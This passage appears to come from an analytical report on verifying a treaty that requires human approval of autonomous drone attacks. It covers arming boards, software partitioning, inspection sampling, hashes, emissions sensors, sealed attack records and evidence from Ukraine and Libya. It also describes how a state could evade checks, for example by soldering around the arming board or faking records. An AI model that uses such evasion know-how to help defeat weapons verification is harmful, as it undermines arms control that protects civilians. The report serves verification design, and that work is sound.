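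Even the better design does not ensure that the drone attacks the target the operator approved. After the operator approves an attack on one lorry, the vision model steers the drone and could turn it towards another within the 60-second limit. The arming board ensures only that somebody approved an attack by that drone. A shorter limit would reduce the problem, but more attacks would fail.

### Can software keep the zones apart?

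Mittelsteadt would leave the operating system closed because states are unlikely to show it to anyone. That works if the open zone has its own hardware, like the arming board. But if the open zone is only a program on the main computer, the operating system can usually change that program's memory, so inspectors can't trust the zone without also trusting the operating system.

One solution is a small, public program that keeps the zones apart. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested something similar on an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird. At first, hackers hired by DARPA easily took over the whole aircraft. Engineers then rebuilt the software using formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to a program's behaviour, and gave the hackers six weeks to break in again. After their first attempts failed, they received access to the part of the system that ran the camera, but they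 couldn't get any further.

Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* reports that the helicopter's mission computer ran a microkernel called seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can communicate. The software was split into two partitions, one for the security-critical code, including the links to the ground station and the flight computer, and the other for the camera software. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes a demonstration in which the camera guided the aircraft into an orbit over a location, although the new design kept the camera's software apart from the flight-critical code. The invented drone needs much the same arrangement, with a vision model that can steer but can't arm the charge.

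The code of seL4 is public, so inspectors could examine it without learning any of the company's secrets. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since demonstrated its own drone mission software running on seL4. But the helicopter's owner wanted to keep the hackers out, whereas in arms control the owner is the one under suspicion and can replace seL4 altogether. Engineers can evidently keep zones apart, but inspectors would still have to check that a given drone's zones are separated.

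### Costs and hidden connections

Many current weapons would be hard to divide in this way because their subsystems are too interconnected. Mittelsteadt expects states to make the changes gradually as they develop new weapons, but the 5,000 existing drones would need a refit. If each arming board cost €200 to make and install, the refit would cost €1 million, though designing and safety-testing a device that controls explosives would probably cost far more. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) proposes a comparable refit for older drones that would secure MAVLink, a popular protocol for messages between drones and ground stations.

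Checkpoints can also slow a weapon down, but the delay matters little here because checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, and a person has usually already spent several seconds deciding.

Showing inspectors part of a weapon also creates a security risk, because an enemy who has read the arming board's code may find a mistake in it. But a good signature scheme stays secure even if everybody knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret, which is why banks rely on published schemes. The approval rule itself, which the state accepted when it joined the agreement, is a greater military weakness because an enemy can prevent the attack by jamming the radio link.

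Inspectors would also have to look for connections missing from the drawings. The main computer might reach the charge through a track buried in the circuit board, or there might be a second detonator. The port for updating the arming board's program looks harmless but could be the most dangerous connection, because if the main computer can write to it, software in quarantine can rewrite the checkpoint. The board should therefore keep its program in memory that nobody can change without replacing the chip. Inspectors could X-ray some boards, take others apart and compare them with a reference board kept under seal. They would also need to follow every wire that leads to the charge, because a single wire bypassing the arming board would defeat it.

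### What a chip can show

A state that refuses software inspection could let inspectors look only at the hardware. Mittelsteadt proposes checking whether a subsystem contains an AI chip, a processor designed for the many parallel calculations that trained models need. This probably reveals less than reading code, because inspectors can't see a chip's design with the naked eye. He recommends it as an initial check to decide which weapons need closer inspection.

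Finding an AI chip in one of the hypothetical drones wouldn't prove a violation, since the state may legally run the vision model in approval mode. Kallenborn (2025) also writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that an AI chip isn't conclusive evidence of an autonomous weapon.

A missing chip is more contentious as evidence. Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, considers it a strong sign that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt finds this reasonable for large drones and vehicles, which must process a lot of data quickly, but warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone.

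Mittelsteadt's caution fits current hardware better. YOLO11n, a small vision model that Ultralytics released in 2024, needs about 6.5 billion operations to search one image. Searching ten images a second takes about 65 billion operations a second, less than a thousandth of the advertised speed of the V-Bat's computer. A Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer with no AI chip, can run the model at roughly ten images a second. An expert quoted in ADF's *Toolkit Offers Way to Navigate AI* (2026) said that it isn't terribly complicated to refit a commercial drone to find a target by camera and fly into it without human guidance.

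AI processors have also become harder to spot, because manufacturers build them into general-purpose chips. NXP's i.MX 8M Plus combines ordinary processor cores with a small neural-network processor rated at 2.3 trillion operations a second. Skynode S, a flight computer that Auterion sells for small military drones, also includes a neural-network processor. An inspector could identify such a part from its number, but could not tell whether the drone's software uses the neural-network processor.

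Like the old guns on warships, an autonomous weapon might not use machine learning. Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves. A drone that dived at anything hot would break the approval rule and could run on a very old processor.

Inspectors can learn much more about the arming board from a missing chip than they can about the whole drone. A vision model with 50 million eight-bit weights takes up 50 megabytes, and a simple controller with 32 kilobytes of memory can hold less than a thousandth of that. Inspectors who find such a controller on the arming board can be confident that the board doesn't run the model itself. They still have to read the controller's program, because a few lines of code are enough to arm the charge when a timer runs out.

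### How many drones to inspect

Inspectors can't take apart 5,000 drones, so they would pick serial numbers at random from the whole declared fleet. Suppose the state has altered 5% of the drones, or 250. Each drone picked has a 95% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that *n* inspections all miss is about 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. After 60 inspections that chance is 4.6%, so inspectors have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone.

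If the state has altered only 1% of the drones, the simple formula gives 299 inspections. The number needed is actually about 290, because inspectors wouldn't examine the same drone twice.

| Altered drones | Share of the fleet | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 6 |
| 250 | 5% | about 60 |
| 50 | 1% | about 290 |
| 10 | 0.2% | about 1,290 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 4,750 |

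These numbers look good by Nitze's standard of catching militarily significant violations in time. Six inspections would probably expose a state that had altered 2,000 drones, but ruling out a single altered drone would mean examining almost the entire fleet. Inspecting 290 drones would still take four teams about 18 days, assuming each drone takes a team two hours and the teams work eight hours a day.

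All these figures assume that an inspection reveals every alteration. If it reveals only half of them, inspectors need to examine about 120 drones instead of 60, and about 580 instead of 290. If their method can't detect a particular alteration, they would miss it even if they examined all 5,000 drones.

The sample also has to be random across the fleet. If all the altered drones are in one of ten depots and inspectors visit one depot, they have a 10% chance of choosing the right one, however many drones they examine there. Undeclared drones can't be in the sample. The state might also use the notice period before an inspection to restore the original software. Replacing an illegal arming board takes longer than reloading a file, which is another reason to build the checkpoint as separate hardware.

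### Hashes and scrambled code

An inspection shows only what was on the drone that day. To check later whether the software has changed, inspectors can compare hashes. In Mittelsteadt's example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the King James Version of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different result, and nobody can practically find another text that produces the same characters.

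Inspectors can also use hashes to check that the arming boards in the depots hold the program they read in the company's code room. They read source code, the version that people write, but the drone runs a translation of it into machine instructions. A company engineer could translate the board's source code on a clean computer while inspectors watched, and the joint office would store the hash of the result. If the program on a board from a depot gave the same hash, inspectors would know that it was the program they had read. The translation has to produce an identical file every time, which takes some care because many translation tools insert the date.

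If inspectors have the drone's own computer calculate the hash, altered software could return a stored copy of the right answer. It would be safer for a state technician to connect a reader that both sides trust, which would read the memory directly and calculate the hash itself. Inspectors could also ask for a hash of the program combined with a random number they choose on the spot, so that an answer prepared in advance would be useless. A cheater might still keep an unaltered copy of the program and calculate the answer from that, though a copy would be hard to hide in the arming board's 32 kilobytes of memory.

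The parties also have to agree on what to hash. Flight logs and camera calibration differ from drone to drone, so a hash of everything would never match. But if the company left out all the settings, and one of them switched on autonomous mode, the hash would match whether or not that mode was on. The parties need a list of every file that can affect firing.

Mittelsteadt imagines a device that hashes a weapon's software from time to time and broadcasts the result to an observer. It would shorten the gaps between checks, but few armies would accept a transmitter that could reveal a drone's position. The device could instead store its results until the next inspection.

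A more ambitious proposal is to build the check into the processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting chips designed for data centres so that they could verify commitments about military systems. If the chip only reported on the software, the owner could stop the reports and break the commitment at any moment, so a chip that enforced the rules would offer a much stronger guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats the use of such chips in drones as more speculative than their use in data centres. It also raises the problem of verifying that the chip is integrated into the weapon, since a drone could carry a working chip that does not control any of its functions.

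Obfuscation would give inspectors more than a hash. It rewrites a program so that it does the same job but people can't understand it. Inspectors could keep the obfuscated copy and compare it directly with the drone's software later. In 2021, however, Mittelsteadt reported an official American estimate that experts could undo the best obfuscation techniques in about a day. Even perfectly obfuscated software can be run, so inspectors could find the vision model's weaknesses by testing an obfuscated copy as easily as by testing the original. Mittelsteadt considers hashing more secure at present, and for the vision model it clearly is.

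### Monitoring a processor's emissions

Hashes describe stored software, whereas the weak radio waves a processor gives off vary with the instructions it runs. Mittelsteadt suggests attaching a sensor to an inspected weapon to record its normal pattern of emissions and alert inspectors if the pattern changes. He cites a study that detected malicious software more than 99% of the time, and concludes that a similar system could detect violations with "certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

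The study doesn't justify that much confidence. In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) recorded the emissions of a clean device running a trusted program, cut the recording into overlapping snippets about five microseconds long, and stored them in a dictionary. To monitor a device, their system matched each new snippet with the most similar dictionary entry and measured the difference. It raised an alarm when the average difference over a short period passed a threshold. The system needed no examples of malicious software and no contact with the device.

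The main experiment used three small programs on a prototype board. Of 2,009 runs, 424 included one of three attacks: ransomware that encrypted 16 bytes of data, a simulated flood of network traffic, or a change to the program itself. The headline result of more than 99.5% is the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms, not a detection rate. It equals the chance that the system rates a random attacked run as more abnormal than a random clean one, which would be 50% if the system were guessing.

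Changes to the program matter most for arms control, because a state could create an autonomous mode by changing the drone's own code. Only 22 runs tested such changes. To catch all of them, Khan and colleagues had to accept false alarms on up to 1% of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12% for the third.

The system did better on three simple machines: a syringe pump, a temperature controller for a soldering iron and a robotic arm. It detected all 75 attacked runs and raised no false alarms on 75 clean ones, even though the change to the temperature controller was just two lines long. However, 75 clean runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A system with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 10% chance of raising none in 75 runs.

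Noise in the signal reduced the score from 99.6% to 95%, and more noise reduced it to 67%, not much better than guessing. The sensor could therefore be difficult to use in a depot full of radios or at an airfield with a radar. On a board that ran Linux, the system needed longer intrusions to reach similar accuracy, about 800 instructions instead of 200. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that large programs were a problem and left processors with several cores to future work. The drone's main computer would almost certainly run large programs and have several cores. *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (2026) studies how to monitor multi-core processors.

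The sensor can detect only code that runs. A hidden autonomous mode gives off no signal while it is switched off, and the instruction that checks whether to switch it on may be far too short to notice.

Emissions can also expose secrets. Mittelsteadt expects them to show that the code has changed without revealing the code itself, but *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026) cites research on extracting neural networks from physical signals, including the magnetic field of a graphics processor. A sensor next to the main computer might let an inspector steal the vision model. The arming board is a better place for the sensor because the board's short program and simple processor are much more like the devices on which the method worked. An information barrier could also limit the sensor's output to "match" or "no match".

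### When most alarms are false

Even a sensor that detects 99% of altered drones can produce mostly false alarms if few drones have been altered. Suppose that it also wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of unaltered drones, which is an assumption and not a finding of the study, and that the state has altered one drone in 1,000. The fleet of 5,000 then has five altered drones, and the sensor detects 4.95 of them on average. It also raises about 50 false alarms among the other 4,995, so only 9% of its roughly 55 alarms are real.

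Weekly checks would produce about 2,600 false alarms a year, and an agreement would be unlikely to last if each one led to an accusation. At the 12% false alarm rate of the worst of the three programs, only about one alarm in 120 would be real, even if the sensor detected every altered drone.

An alarm should therefore lead to another check. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the sensor's, about 91% of the drones that fail both checks are real violations. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, if the company installs a legitimate update and the joint office has no record of it, neither the emissions nor the hash will match the office's records.

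The total number of alarms can be informative even when each alarm is weak evidence. If the state altered 2,000 drones, the sensors would raise about 2,010 alarms instead of the usual 50. Inspectors would still have to rule out a harmless cause that affected the whole fleet, most likely an update.

### Updates that don't need a new inspection

An army at war may want to retrain its vision model every week, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. Each new version changes the software's hash and perhaps its emissions. If inspectors needed two weeks to examine each version, they would be 26 versions behind after a year. The state would either send soldiers into battle with outdated software or, more probably, deploy new versions before they had been inspected.

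Separate zones avoid most of this problem. Inspectors already assume that the quarantine zone contains AI that could order an attack, so a new vision model doesn't weaken their conclusion. The company could update the model as often as it liked without telling anyone, as long as it didn't change the button, the signing chip, the arming board or their connections. The doctoral student could help retrain the model without making another inspection necessary.

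Civilian regulators make a similar distinction for measuring instruments such as scales and petrol pumps. OIML's *General requirements for software-controlled measuring instruments* (2023) sets requirements for the "legally relevant" functions of their software. WELMEC's European guidance, *Guide 7.2* (2023), has chapters on separating that software from the rest and on downloading new versions of it. WELMEC's *Guide 7.2* (2026) defines an audit trail as a time-stamped record of events such as software updates. A drone's software could be divided in the same way, although a drone is a much harder case than a shop's scales, which anyone can test with a known weight.

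An update procedure for the drones might have these rules, which nobody has tried:

| Change | Notice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model, navigation or radio software | None | None, unless it needs a new connection to the arming board |
| Arming board or signing chip | 30 days | Inspectors read the changed code, record its new hash and examine a new random sample |
| Urgent safety repair to the arming board | The day of the repair | The same check within 30 days |
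| Spare part of an approved design | The next yearly declaration | Serial numbers and random samples |

Countries that buy weapons could demand some of this in their contracts. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) recommends that African governments require notice of material changes and verification at delivery and after updates, with the right to suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims fail. A buyer has more leverage than a rival state because the supplier wants the sale. But verification after every update would recreate the backlog, so limiting it to changes that affect firing would be better.

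The rule for urgent repairs is the easiest to abuse. A state preparing for war could announce a safety problem, replace all 5,000 arming boards and attack before the 30 days were over. The agreement could limit urgent repairs to 100 drones at a time and require an inspection before the state repairs more.

A state can also ignore the procedure. If a technician needs half an hour to open a drone and solder a wire around the arming board, 50 technicians could convert the whole fleet in 50 hours. The next inspectors would find broken seals and fresh solder, but by then the war might have started. Mittelsteadt's method resolves much of the complaint about secrecy and complexity, at least for drones with a suitable design, but it doesn't resolve Altmann's objection about later changes. For this reason, Gubrud and Altmann had proposed a different check, which uses sealed records to establish after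 an attack whether a person had ordered it.

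## Checking after an attack whether a person ordered it

Later updates to a drone's software don't affect sealed records, because the records cover attacks that have already happened. A state would record each attack as it took place and keep the recording. Inspectors would hold only a short code that lets them check, months later, whether anyone had altered the recording. Nobody has put such a system into service, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that it still needed development and testing.

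### The glass box

In Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 proposal, the record starts at the operator's console. It contains the video and other data the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands and screen, the commands the console received, and codes for the operator and the commander responsible. The operator and commander could each carry their code on a physical key, and the weapon wouldn't work without the keys.

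The state keeps a short stretch of this data, up to and including the order to attack, as the main record of the attack. A device at the console stores the time of the order and the record's hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier". They call the device a "glass box" rather than a black box because everyone would know how its hardware and software work.

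The weapon carries a glass box too. It detects a shot or missile launch, records the time and stores a hash of the weapon's data. Straight after the attack, the console sends its identifier to the weapon over their normal link, and the weapon's box stores a copy. This copy shows that the weapon was in contact with that console. The recorded time of the order must be earlier than that of the shot or launch, because a later order can't have caused the attack.

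States would have to register every remotely operated weapon. Inspectors would visit from time to time to collect the hashes of the attack records and check that the boxes still worked. If somebody questioned an attack, the state would hand over only the record of that attack, and the inspectors would calculate its hash and compare it with the one they had collected.

Altmann's later version adds that inspectors could download identifiers from a national server instead of waiting for the next visit. They would choose attacks at random or because of a suspicion, and ask for the records once the records no longer mattered to the fighting. The wait could last months, though probably not much more than a year.

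The later version also covers weapons that destroy themselves, as the invented state's drones do. Because the explosion would destroy any box on board, the drone would send its data to the control station before the attack, and the station would calculate and store both hashes. This also saves money. Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood drone, reportedly cost about $300 at first, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, so a $50 box would have added a sixth to its price. But because the station stores both hashes, a state that can fool it can fake both halves of the evidence. Altmann acknowledges that somebody still has to work out the rules for such weapons and study how states might cheat.

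### One attack, three results

Suppose drone 2741 attacks a lorry. The times and codes below are invented, and the hashes have eight characters instead of the usual 64.

1. At 14:02:10 the drone's picture of the lorry reaches the operator, along with a random number from the arming board.
2. At 14:02:31 the operator presses the button. The glass box stores this time and the hash of the console record, 7C1E90AB.
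3. At 14:02:32 the arming board accepts the approval, connects the charge and reports this to the console.
4. At 14:02:58 the drone hits the lorry. The glass box hashes the data that the drone sent before impact and stores the result, 41F8D236.

Inspectors from the joint office collect the identifiers at the end of the month. Seven months later, a neighbouring state alleges that the drone chose the lorry by itself, and the joint office asks for the record. The table shows three possible outcomes.

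| | Matching record | Altered record | Weapon fired early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's approval | 14:02:31 | 14:02:31 | 14:02:31 |
| Charge connected | 14:02:32 | 14:02:32 | 14:02:19 |
| Hash collected by inspectors | 7C1E90AB | 7C1E90AB | 7C1E90AB |
| Hash of the record handed over | 7C1E90AB | E2045B7D | 7C1E90AB |
| Conclusion | The approval came first, and the record is unchanged | The record has changed since the attack | The approval came too late to cause the attack |

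In the second case, the picture may have shown a bus until an officer replaced it with a lorry. A failing disk that lost a single bit would also change the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. The state has still failed to produce the record it promised to keep, and this should count against it under the agreement unless it has a backup that matches the hash.

In the third case, nobody has edited the record. The charge was connected nine seconds after the picture arrived, while the operator was still looking at it, so the operator approved an attack that had already begun. The innocent explanation is that a clock was wrong. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts about 1.7 seconds a day, or about 12 seconds a week, so technicians should set both clocks before every flight.

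The arming board could also establish the order of events without a clock. Its report to the console can include the operator's signed approval, which didn't exist until the operator pressed the button. The approval includes the random number, which didn't exist until the board generated it. If the report contains both, the board must have sent it after the approval.

### What a matching record leaves open

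If a record matches its hash, the state hasn't changed the record since the inspectors collected the hash. A cheating state therefore has to fake its records before it knows which attacks the inspectors will pick. If 100 of 1,000 recorded attacks had no real approval and inspectors opened 30 records at random, they would have about a 96% chance of opening at least one fake, though they would still have to recognise it as fake.

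The record gives only indirect evidence of whether the operator exercised any judgement. This operator had 21 seconds with the picture. If the records showed 300 approvals in a row at two seconds each, inspectors would have good reason to doubt that anyone was making a decision. But a person can also look at a screen for 21 seconds without paying attention. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. A clear picture of a lorry might meet that standard, but a grey smudge labelled "military lorry, 94%" wouldn't. Inspectors could see which the operator had been shown.

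It is also difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, as Gubrud and Altmann concede. The physical key shows only that somebody's key was in the console. Soldiers can lend each other keys, and a state could leave one plugged in and have a machine press the button. Gubrud and Altmann's video of the operator's hands is weaker evidence now than it was in 2013, because software can generate such a video, and a fake recording can be hashed just like a real one.

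Unregistered drones leave no records. For registered ones, inspectors can at least compare the number used up with the number of attacks recorded. If the state has used up 1,300 drones and has records of 1,100 attacks, it has to account for the other 200. Some will have crashed, and the enemy will have shot down or jammed others. In a long war, these losses could be large enough to hide many illegal attacks.

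Jamming can also leave gaps in the record. If it blocks the approval, the drone must not attack. If it starts after the approval, the drone can legally finish the attack, but its last data never reach the console. CSIS reports that the Molniya, for example, continues its attack if the signal fails after an operator has locked onto a target. An agreement can't treat every incomplete record as a violation, because an enemy's jammers could then make a state that complied look guilty. The console's half of the record would still show that somebody approved an attack before the link failed, but not what the drone then hit.

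### What the identifiers give away

Anyone who stole the database of identifiers would learn when the state attacks and how often, because each hash has a time next to it. Gubrud and Altmann thought a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", which is roughly true of the hashes but not of the times. A jump from 40 records a day to 400 suggests an offensive, and a regular gap before dawn suggests when the operators change shifts. A thief could also use the total to estimate how many drones are left. If a state started with 5,000 and each of 3,800 recorded attacks destroyed one, it has at most 1,200 left.

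Collecting the identifiers only once a month would make them less useful to an enemy. But until the inspectors collect them, only the box's seals and casing stop the state from replacing the identifiers. Downloads from a national server would shorten that period, but would also give the joint office something close to a live log of the war.

Dummy records would hide the pattern of attacks better. Each console could produce one hash every minute, with the exact time of any attack inside the hashed record instead of next to it. The joint office would then receive 1,440 hashes a day from each console, in both war and peace. But most random checks would find only dummy records. If one minute in 500 contained an attack, inspectors would have to open about 15,000 records to see 30 attacks, unless the state told them after a year which records were real.

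Predictable records are a problem even without the times. Altmann's claim that it is impossible to reconstruct the original information from a hash holds only if nobody can guess that information. Suppose the state hashes the record of who approved an attack separately from the video, so that it can reveal the first without showing the second. If that record contains one of 5,000 drone numbers and one of 200 operator codes, there are a million possible combinations. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test them all and find the match in a thousandth of a second.

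The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to each part before hashing it. With 128 random bits, the same computer would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try every possibility. The state keeps the random number with the record and discloses both. It can't use the number to cheat, because finding a different record and number with the same hash is also impractical.

### Judging a weapon by what it does

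Glass boxes work only if the state installs them. In 2025 Kallenborn proposed looking for evidence that investigators could gather without the state's help. Arms control has traditionally relied on monitoring production, which makes sense for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because they require special materials, equipment and skills. Building a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills. Kallenborn therefore wants investigators to establish whether an army is using or has used a forbidden weapon, and he wants governments to punish it if so.

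The table lists the main signs and an innocent explanation for each. The explanation about GPS routes is Kallenborn's, and most of the others follow from how drones work.

| Sign | Why it suggests autonomy | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast reactions | A person needs time to look and decide | The operator approved the target earlier, and the drone was waiting for a clear path |
| Hundreds of drones at once | There may be too few people to control them | The drones are following GPS routes that people programmed |
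| A group that adapts together | The drones seem to be responding to events | One operator is redirecting the group, or software handles the flying while people choose the targets |
| A recovered drone with no receiver | Nobody could have sent it an approval | It was flying to fixed coordinates |
| Intercepted talk of autonomous attacks | Commanders seem to have planned them | Boasting, a planted message or an order that nobody carried out |

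Reaction speed is probably the weakest of these kinds of evidence in practice. If a lorry comes out of a tunnel and a drone dives at it 0.3 seconds later, a person can hardly have approved the attack in between. But an observer on the ground doesn't know when the lorry first appeared on the drone's camera, or whether the operator had been following it since before it entered the tunnel.

The number of attacks is more useful as evidence when it can be compared with a register of control consoles. Suppose 300 drones attack 300 moving vehicles within a minute. If an operator needs 20 seconds to approve each attack, the state needs at least 100 operators. If it has declared only 60 consoles, it would have to explain how people approved every attack. Altmann suggests a similar test for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

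A recovered drone can give investigators flight logs, images and video as well as hardware. If the drone can't receive remote commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence of autonomy. But the drones most worth examining may be the hardest to get evidence from, because military models can encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

### Wreckage from Ukraine

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a new Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that it also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. A pilot could therefore steer it over the phone network, so nobody could tell from the parts alone whether the pilot or the drone had chosen a given target.

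The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered that October and November had no modem or other outside link. Largely for this reason, CSIS, a think tank in Washington, judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

One of its examples is less convincing. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS attributes this to the drones' own decisions, but V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator could have spotted the crowd and redirected them. CSIS also suggests the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings, but says it can't confirm this.

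A weapon's behaviour can also suggest that a person was steering it. Russian reports said the Lancet, a drone that tracks targets with an older NVIDIA module, had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who discussed footage of one such strike with CSIS thought the flight path looked more like human steering than autonomous guidance.

The most detailed case is from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching its target.

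The investigators' evidence covers several of Kallenborn's signs. The drones had cameras but no antennas. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. The wreckage contained an NVIDIA Jetson Orin computer. Its unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

Most of this has an innocent explanation when each piece is considered separately. A drone without an antenna may be flying to fixed coordinates. The computer and the terrain pictures could be for navigation without GPS. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists this among the narrow tasks that machine learning performs in drones that still rely on an operator to identify targets. The target code is much harder to explain, because a drone that only flies to coordinates has no need to recognise a propane tank,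 and without an antenna no operator could have confirmed what it had found.

The code seems like better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the NVIDIA module, though Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the module was "the best proof." The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same kind of module in a Russian cruise missile that August, and the module alone doesn't show who picks the missile's targets.

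The main weakness of the case is that one side in the war did the examination. Reporters photographed the wreckage of two drones, but the newspaper's report doesn't include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, according to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026). NVIDIA confirmed from the photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin, but outsiders can't learn anything about the code from that. An investigating body could do better by copying the memory in front of witnesses, publishing its hash the same day and giving copies to laboratories in neutral countries.

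Even if every finding is correct, Russia could argue that a person ordered the attack by choosing the petrol station. The invented agreement would have to rule out that defence by requiring the operator to approve a target after the drone has found it. Under that rule, a drone with no link to its operator couldn't legally search for its own target.

In one Ukrainian case, the evidence is an admission rather than wreckage. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten drones were sent to the front in 2024 to attack whatever they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that there was no video or other link to the drones, so nobody watched the attacks. Based on later flights by piloted drones, the victims were thought to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled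 Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. An admission like this is stronger evidence than an enemy's accusation, but Kokhanovskyy may have a commercial interest in the claim, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) sensibly qualifies it with "if true".

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A famous allegation can rest on little evidence, as the dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, described an offensive that began in March 2020. Tripoli government forces pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that those troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to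 an operator. News outlets reported that robots might have hunted people by themselves for the first time.

The wording supports much less than that. The "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the troops, and a drone that doesn't require a link may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel didn't say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

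Experts drew different conclusions. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the Red Cross, reprints an article in which Kallenborn says the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to tell which weapon caused particular deaths.

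The denials don't settle the matter either. The manufacturer denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But the panel was describing an offensive by Libyan forces, which may not have followed Turkish procedure. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives denials of autonomy about as little weight as marketing claims about AI.

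The evidence that the Kargu-2 attacked by itself is weak when judged by Kallenborn's signs. The panel's account of the attack contains no reaction times, drone count, intercepted orders or analysis of a recovered Kargu's software. UNIDIR complains of "scant technical detail". The panel separately found that Turkey had transferred the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo. An inspection body should conclude that the drone was in Libya and may well have been able to attack by itself, but that nobody has shown that it did.

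Glass boxes could have helped Turkey and its Libyan allies as much as their accusers. If a person had approved each attack, Turkey and its allies could have settled the dispute by disclosing a few sealed records. But a state that ships drones in breach of an embargo is unlikely to register them with inspectors beforehand.

### Checking use instead of research

Checking after an attack is the least intrusive approach for companies and universities, because the armed forces hold the attack records and the wreckage comes from the battlefield. It also works however the state obtained its autonomous mode, whether from a university, a foreign supplier or two independent engineers.

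This method produces evidence only after people have died. Kallenborn accepts that checking how weapons were used won't deter every violation, but hopes it will discourage the most flagrant ones and strengthen norms. Even that depends on other governments being willing to impose sanctions for an attack that may have happened a year earlier.

The delay matters less in a long war than in a single mass attack. In a war that lasts for years, with thousands of attacks, a state that starts to let its drones choose their own targets risks exposure while it still needs allies, imports and spare parts. A state that plans to launch all 5,000 drones in one night has much less to fear, because it may have won by the time anyone asks for the records and can then refuse to hand them over. The arming boards and depot inspections are more useful against that threat.

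An investigation may also require a company to disclose some of its research. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's target code because nobody had encrypted it. If one of the invented state's drones hit a bus and the drone's memory was encrypted or destroyed, the joint office might ask which version of the vision model it had carried and what that version was trained to recognise. The company would then have to answer questions about a model it needs to keep secret.

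## Proving facts about an AI model without handing it over

Cryptography and special processors let inspectors learn some agreed facts about the company's vision model while its weights stay secret. Engineers developed most of these methods for commercial AI services, and no treaty applies them to weapons.

### Claims about a model and claims about a weapon

The drone's vision model has the same weights in approval mode and autonomous mode, so even a perfect proof about the weights would not show who authorises an attack. Verifying the agreement's central rule would still depend on the arming boards, depot inspections and attack records.

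| Claim | Does evidence about the model help? |
|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | No, this depends on the control path |
| The state has no more than 5,000 armed drones | No |
| The model doesn't mark people as targets | Yes, for the kinds of picture in the test |
| The drone that hit a bus had mistaken it for an armoured vehicle | Yes, if the picture survives |
| The company trained the model only on declared images | In principle, but the proof is very expensive |

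Model tests therefore matter most when an agreement restricts what a weapon may target. Suppose the states add a rule that the model may mark a person as a target in at most one in 1,000 pictures of people. A confidential test could check whether the model follows this rule while revealing much less about its mistakes than an ordinary inspection would.

### A confidential test

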